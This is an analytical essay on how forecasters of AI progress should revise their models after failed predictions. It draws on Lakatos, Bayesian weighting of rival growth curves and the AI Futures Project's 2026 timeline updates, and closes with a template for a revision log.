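The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos built a theory of scientific progress on this distinction around 1970. He described a research programme as a hard core of claims that its supporters protect, surrounded by assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. In a singularity-style forecast, the core is the claim that AI progress speeds up further AI progress. Forecasters can adjust the doubling time, the exact curve and their beliefs about measurement error while keeping that core. Lakatos called a programme progressive if its adjustments predict new facts and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if they only account for facts already known.

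When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's theory and added an unseen planet. This revision predicted the planet's position, and in 1846 observers found Neptune within a degree of it. Le Verrier later tried to explain Mercury's orbit in the same way, but nobody ever found the planet he proposed. Einstein explained the orbit in 1915 by replacing Newton's theory. Runchey uses Mercury as his example of a prediction specific enough for observations to contradict.

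The United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates, which Astral Codex Ten criticises, look more like degeneration. Birth rates keep falling steadily, but each new projection starts from the latest, lower figure and again predicts that the fall will slow. The revisions correct the starting point but keep the assumption that made the earlier projections wrong. A forecaster who postpones a hyperbola's critical date by a year every year makes the same mistake.

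Lakatos set no deadline for giving up a degenerating programme. He thought scientists could reasonably stay with one in the hope that it would recover, provided they kept an honest public record of how it was doing. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that a standard without a time limit rules nothing out. A forecaster can add a limit, for example by promising to retire the model if the new predictions fail for two revisions in a row. If each prediction is an 80% interval and the errors are independent, a correct model would fail twice in a row only 4% of the time.

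### From checking the data to dropping the mechanism

| Step | Evidence that justifies it | New prediction it must bring |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the data | The tasks, scoring rules or selection of models changed, or the result depends on one analytical choice | Undoing the change brings the measurement back towards the old forecast |
| 2. Re-estimate the parameters | The pace was wrong, but the curve still has the right shape | The next results fall within a stated range around the new pace |
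| 3. Add a structural break | The pace changed once, for a reason the forecaster can date without looking at the curve | The new pace holds, with no further break for a stated period |
| 4. Change the curve | The doubling ratio stays clearly different from the one the curve requires | Later results fall in a range that the old curve excludes |
| 5. Drop the mechanism | AI does far more of the research, but efficiency grows no faster relative to purchased inputs | Progress slows when growth in staff and compute slows |

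The first step can matter a lot. In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other choices in the analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the earlier growth may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change.

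Suppose an analysis finds that progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, but a forecaster blames the analysis and concludes that the true figure is 1.1. The earlier rate was about 15 points a year on Anthropic's capability index, so 1.1 predicts a gain of about 17 points over the next year, while 1.9 predicts about 29. At the usual five points per doubling of the time horizon, the difference is more than two doublings, so next year's scores could show that the forecaster was wrong to blame the analysis.

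Outsiders can do only part of this check, because Anthropic withheld most of the key evidence. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The check has to be just as strict when the result is welcome. In January 2026, METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and its estimate of the pace rose sharply. Believers in acceleration had as much reason to examine that change as sceptics did.

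Re-estimating a parameter is reasonable after one or two misses, but the forecaster should watch the direction of the revisions. Anyone who expects to shorten the doubling time again next quarter should shorten it now. Five revisions in a row in the same direction suggest that the curve is wrong, because that would happen only about 6% of the time if revisions were equally likely to go either way.

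A structural break needs stronger evidence because the analyst can place it wherever it most improves the fit. Under the AICc criterion used earlier, adding a break with a free date and a new slope to an exponential fitted to 15 models is justified only if it reduces the sum of squared errors by at least 43%. The threshold for a hyperbola is 22%. A break is more credible when it has a known cause. For example, separate trends for reasoning models predicted best in Epoch AI's comparison.

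The cause also has to last as long as the change in pace. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, a trove of new data or a research breakthrough may have started Anthropic's speed-up but can't explain why it continued. This is a good argument against a single discovery as the cause, since that would raise scores once and then stop helping, but it is weaker against a larger research staff, because extra researchers can raise the growth rate for some time.

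Before changing the curve, the forecaster should check whether the series mixes several trends. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annualised 8x in early 2026. Two exponential trends are enough to produce this apparently superexponential growth. OpenAI had been growing 3x to 4x a year and Anthropic 10x. If one company starts nine times as large as the other and they grow 3.5x and 10x a year, their combined revenue grows 4.2x, 5.1x, 6.6x, 8.2x and then 9.2x in successive years. Growth would then level off at 10x, whereas hyperbolic growth would pass it.

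The last step, dropping the feedback mechanism, depends on evidence about research itself, because a hyperbola can also fail when the feedback is real but too weak. Direct evidence that the feedback is absent justifies dropping the mechanism without trying the smaller revisions first. The forecaster then can't use feedback to explain the next speed-up without testing for it again.

### Updating the weights of rival curves

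A forecaster can keep several curves and update their weights as data arrive, rather than choosing one curve and repairing it after each miss. Suppose the time horizon now doubles every 4 months. The forecaster assigns 50% probability to an exponential, 30% to a hyperbola on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 20% to a slowing curve on which each doubling takes 10% longer. The three curves predict 6.0, 8.7 and 4.9 doublings over the next 24 months.

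Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability density that the curve gave to the result, then rescales the products to add up to 100%. With normally distributed errors, the density is proportional to

exp(−(x − m)²/(2s²))

where x is the observed number of doublings, m the predicted number and s the standard error. For 6.5 observed doublings and a standard error of 1, the values are 0.88, 0.09 and 0.29. Multiplying by the weights gives 0.441, 0.027 and 0.058, which rescale to 84%, 5% and 11%.

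| | Exponential | Hyperbola | Slowing curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings predicted after 24 months | 6.0 | 8.7 | 4.9 |
| Weight before the result | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| After 6.5 doublings, standard error 1 | 84% | 5% | 11% |
| After 6.5 doublings, standard error 2 | 61% | 21% | 18% |
| After "at least 6.5 doublings", standard error 1 | 33% | 64% | 3% |

A standard error of one doubling means the growth in the horizon is uncertain by a factor of 2. If the growth is uncertain by a factor of 4, the standard error is two doublings, and the same result hardly distinguishes between the curves. The hyperbola then keeps about two thirds of its weight instead of a sixth.

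Even the precise result counts only against this hyperbola. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, there would be 7.0 doublings after 24 months, which is about as close to 6.5 as the exponential's prediction is. A forecaster who switches from 10% to 5% after seeing the result has so far only adjusted the model to fit a result it failed to predict. The switch becomes a progressive revision if they also commit to the new model's prediction for month 36, which is 11.7 doublings against the exponential's 9, and that prediction comes true.

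The last row of the table applies when the tasks are too easy to measure a model's horizon, so METR can report only that the horizon has doubled at least 6.5 times. The forecaster then uses the probability each curve gave to at least 6.5 doublings, as when fitting curves to a lower bound. That probability is 31% for the exponential, 99% for the hyperbola and 6% for the slowing curve. This more than doubles the hyperbola's weight, whereas using the density at 6.5 would cut it to 5%.

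But a lower bound is weak evidence of how high the true value is. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted the model's jump in ECI into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon, from about 12 hours to 87. METR later reported a horizon of at least 16 hours. If the typical error is a factor of 2, the 87-hour forecast gave a horizon of at least 16 hours a probability of 99%. Continuing the 4-month doubling for two months gives a forecast of 17 hours and a probability of 53%. The bound therefore favoured the higher forecast by less than two to one. If GPT-6 Astra is the stronger model and its reported horizon of about 40 hours is right, 87 hours was much too high.

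### Keeping a weight for "none of these"

Because the weights always add up to 100%, the least bad curve gains weight even when every curve has failed. If the forecaster observes 12 doublings instead of 6.5, the hyperbola's weight jumps from 30% to more than 99.99%, although its prediction was too low by 3.3 standard errors.

The forecaster can prevent this by reserving, say, 10% for "none of these" and reducing the other weights in proportion. This option also needs a predicted distribution, which could be spread evenly from 0 to 15 doublings. After 12 doublings, the weight on "none of these" rises to 94% and the hyperbola gets only 6%, which is a clear reason to look for a new model. After 6.5 doublings, it falls to 3%, so the reserve has little effect on the forecast when one of the curves fits. A commenter on *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* similarly recommends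 some hedging against unknown unknowns, but argues that an imperfect probabilistic model is better than none.

Counting related measures as independent produces the same kind of false confidence. Suppose the time horizon and ECI, converted into doublings, both come to 6.5 with a standard error of 1. Applying Bayes' rule twice gives the exponential a weight of 95% and the hyperbola less than 1%. But both measures test the same models on similar tasks. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the correct weights are 86% and 4%, almost the same as after one measure. Adding more measures with the same correlation cannot reduce the combined standard error below 0.89. A horizon calculated from ECI, like the 87-hour figure, adds no evidence beyond the ECI score used to calculate it.

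### The AI Futures Project's revisions through 2026

The AI Futures Project's repeated revisions of its forecasts show how these steps work in practice. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) predicted full automation of coding about 3 to 5 years later than the AI 2027 model did. A significant part of the change came about because the forecasters expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

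The first revision of 2026 moved the forecast dates earlier instead. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) appeared in April, after METR had changed its task suite and the project had added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought necessary for an "automated coder" from three years to one. The project defines an automated coder as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. Kokotajlo's median date for reaching that point moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

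The new doubling times came mostly from data, although METR's new tasks caused part of the change. The lower required horizon was Kokotajlo's judgement, based on how impressive he found Claude Opus 4.6. We can calculate the effects of these two revisions separately. Suppose the 80% horizon starts at one hour and grows exponentially, and a working year has 2,000 hours. Reaching three working years takes 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old pace and 50 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one working year then saves another 6 months. The project uses a more complicated model, but it could report the two effects separately in the same way.

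*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) acknowledges "huge weaknesses" in relying on time horizons. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree about how strongly the trend should accelerate. The update therefore adds two other ways to estimate when coding will be automated, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the companies' software engineers.

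They estimate how quickly uplift minus 1 doubles, because an uplift of 1 means AI gives no help. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast and the excess of 0.5 doubles every six months, uplift reaches 2, 3, 5 and 9 over the next two years. If the true starting figure were 1.25, each of these levels would arrive six months later. Exaggerating the excess by a constant factor therefore does limited harm, but an exaggeration that grows over time would make the estimated doubling time too short.

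Revenue has different problems. Readers commenting on the AI Futures Project's post objected that competition can hold revenue down even as capability rises, and that pilot projects and vendor-financed deals can push it up. The indicators had also disagreed before. The project's grading of AI 2027 put uplift far behind the scenario, but according to a reply posted on Second Thoughts, revenue later overtook the scenario. When indicators disagree this much, a forecaster can change the result by choosing which ones to add, and should record that choice as a judgement. The August revision moved the forecasts only slightly earlier.

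METR's November assessment had a much larger effect. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration was due to AI. Since 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 is about 0.7, the speed-up caused by AI would be about 1.7, which is the figure *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses. Less than three months earlier, even the project's most aggressive forecast had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

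All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Once that milestone is reached, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The table separates what the project learned from what it decided.

| Revision | New data | Judgement | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Not the main reason given | AI will speed up research less before coding is automated | Automated coding 3 to 5 years later |
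| April 2026 | METR's new task suite and three newly evaluated models | Kokotajlo's required horizon cut from three years to one | Automated coder about 1.5 years earlier |
| August 2026 | Uplift and revenue | Using both alongside time horizons | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | METR's assessment of Anthropic | Accepting METR's guess about AI's contribution and choosing how to extrapolate it | Superhuman researcher in 2027; Kokotajlo's median had been around the end of 2028 and Lifland's about 2030 |

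The April and November rows concern different milestones, so their dates can't form a single series.

One of the November methods kept the existing model and discarded every simulated future that didn't match METR's estimate. The remaining futures had a median date of February 2027, only three months away. A weight for "none of these" would help here. Suppose the forecasters had given a 10% chance to their model being wrong and, if it was wrong, a 20% chance to such a speed-up. The model gave the result less than a 4% chance, so the chance that the model was wrong would rise to at least 36%. The remaining futures may then be only the least inaccurate ones that a wrong model produced. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons why the model was wrong but reached no strong conclusions.

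Their other methods gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. These methods extrapolated trends in research taste (skill at choosing which ideas to pursue), engineers' self-reported uplift and Anthropic's automation levels, among other things. The agreement between the dates is weaker support than it seems, because most of the figures come from the same company in the same year. Some of the figures are also poor evidence. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people put little effort into them.

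In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He also thinks the forecasters should have updated months earlier. In a previous post, he noted that the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had already included an estimate of at least a 1.5x speed-up six weeks before METR's report. His criticism of the timing is fair, because a forecaster who had recorded the 1.5x when it appeared would have found the November figure much less surprising.

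The November revision takes the kind of risk Lakatos's standard calls for, since its prediction is clear and the end of 2027 is close. An earlier test would also help. The project also ran its filtered model on the assumption that AI had sped up progress by 1.2x in May 2026. A rise from 1.2x to 1.7x means that the excess over 1 grew 3.5-fold in six months, from 0.2 to 0.7. If it grows by the same factor again, progress in May 2027 will be about 3.5 times as fast as the historical rate. If the speedup is still near 1.7x then, that would suggest a one-time increase instead. The project's next post, on 18 November, proposed a way to slow frontier development and didn't revise the forecast again.

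### A revision log

A revision log helps tell progress from repair only if the forecaster never edits old entries. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* contains a good example of an honest entry. It revises an earlier prediction that time horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check would be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, and now puts the figure at around 20 times. It calls this a key error and links to the old prediction.

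The log should also include changes of mind that didn't come from new data. One commenter on the April post, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), first placed his views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then moved closer to Lifland's, mostly from thinking more carefully. The log should record the width of the forecast too. The AI Futures Project told a reader that uncertainty should fall on average as new data arrives, but can grow if progress turns out slower, because the possible dates then spread over more years.

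The template below uses Kokotajlo's April revision as an example. The effects come from the simplified exponential calculation above, and the new prediction is one that such a revision could have included.

| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Date | When the revision takes effect | 2 April 2026 |
| Trigger | The result, its error and the edition of the data | METR's January 2026 suite, with three newly evaluated models |
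| Old forecast | Median, interval and the new result's predictive quantile | Automated coder in late 2029 (median) |
| Data check | Any change in tasks, scoring or selection | New tasks, so part of the faster pace may come from the measure |
| Step | The most drastic of the five steps taken | Re-estimated parameters |
| Changes from data | Old and new values | Doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 |
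| Changes from judgement | Old and new values, with the reason | Required 80% horizon from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 was impressive |
| Separate effects | How far each change moves the date | About 19 months for the doubling time, then 6 for the required horizon |
| Weights | Each rival curve and "none of these", before and after | Not applicable to a single model |
| New forecast | Median and interval for the same milestone | Automated coder in mid-2028 (median) |
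| New prediction | Quantity, date and result that would count as failure | 80% horizon 8 times as long by April 2027 on the same tasks; fails below 4.5 times, the old pace |
| Outcome | Filled in on the stated date, whatever the result | Due April 2027 |
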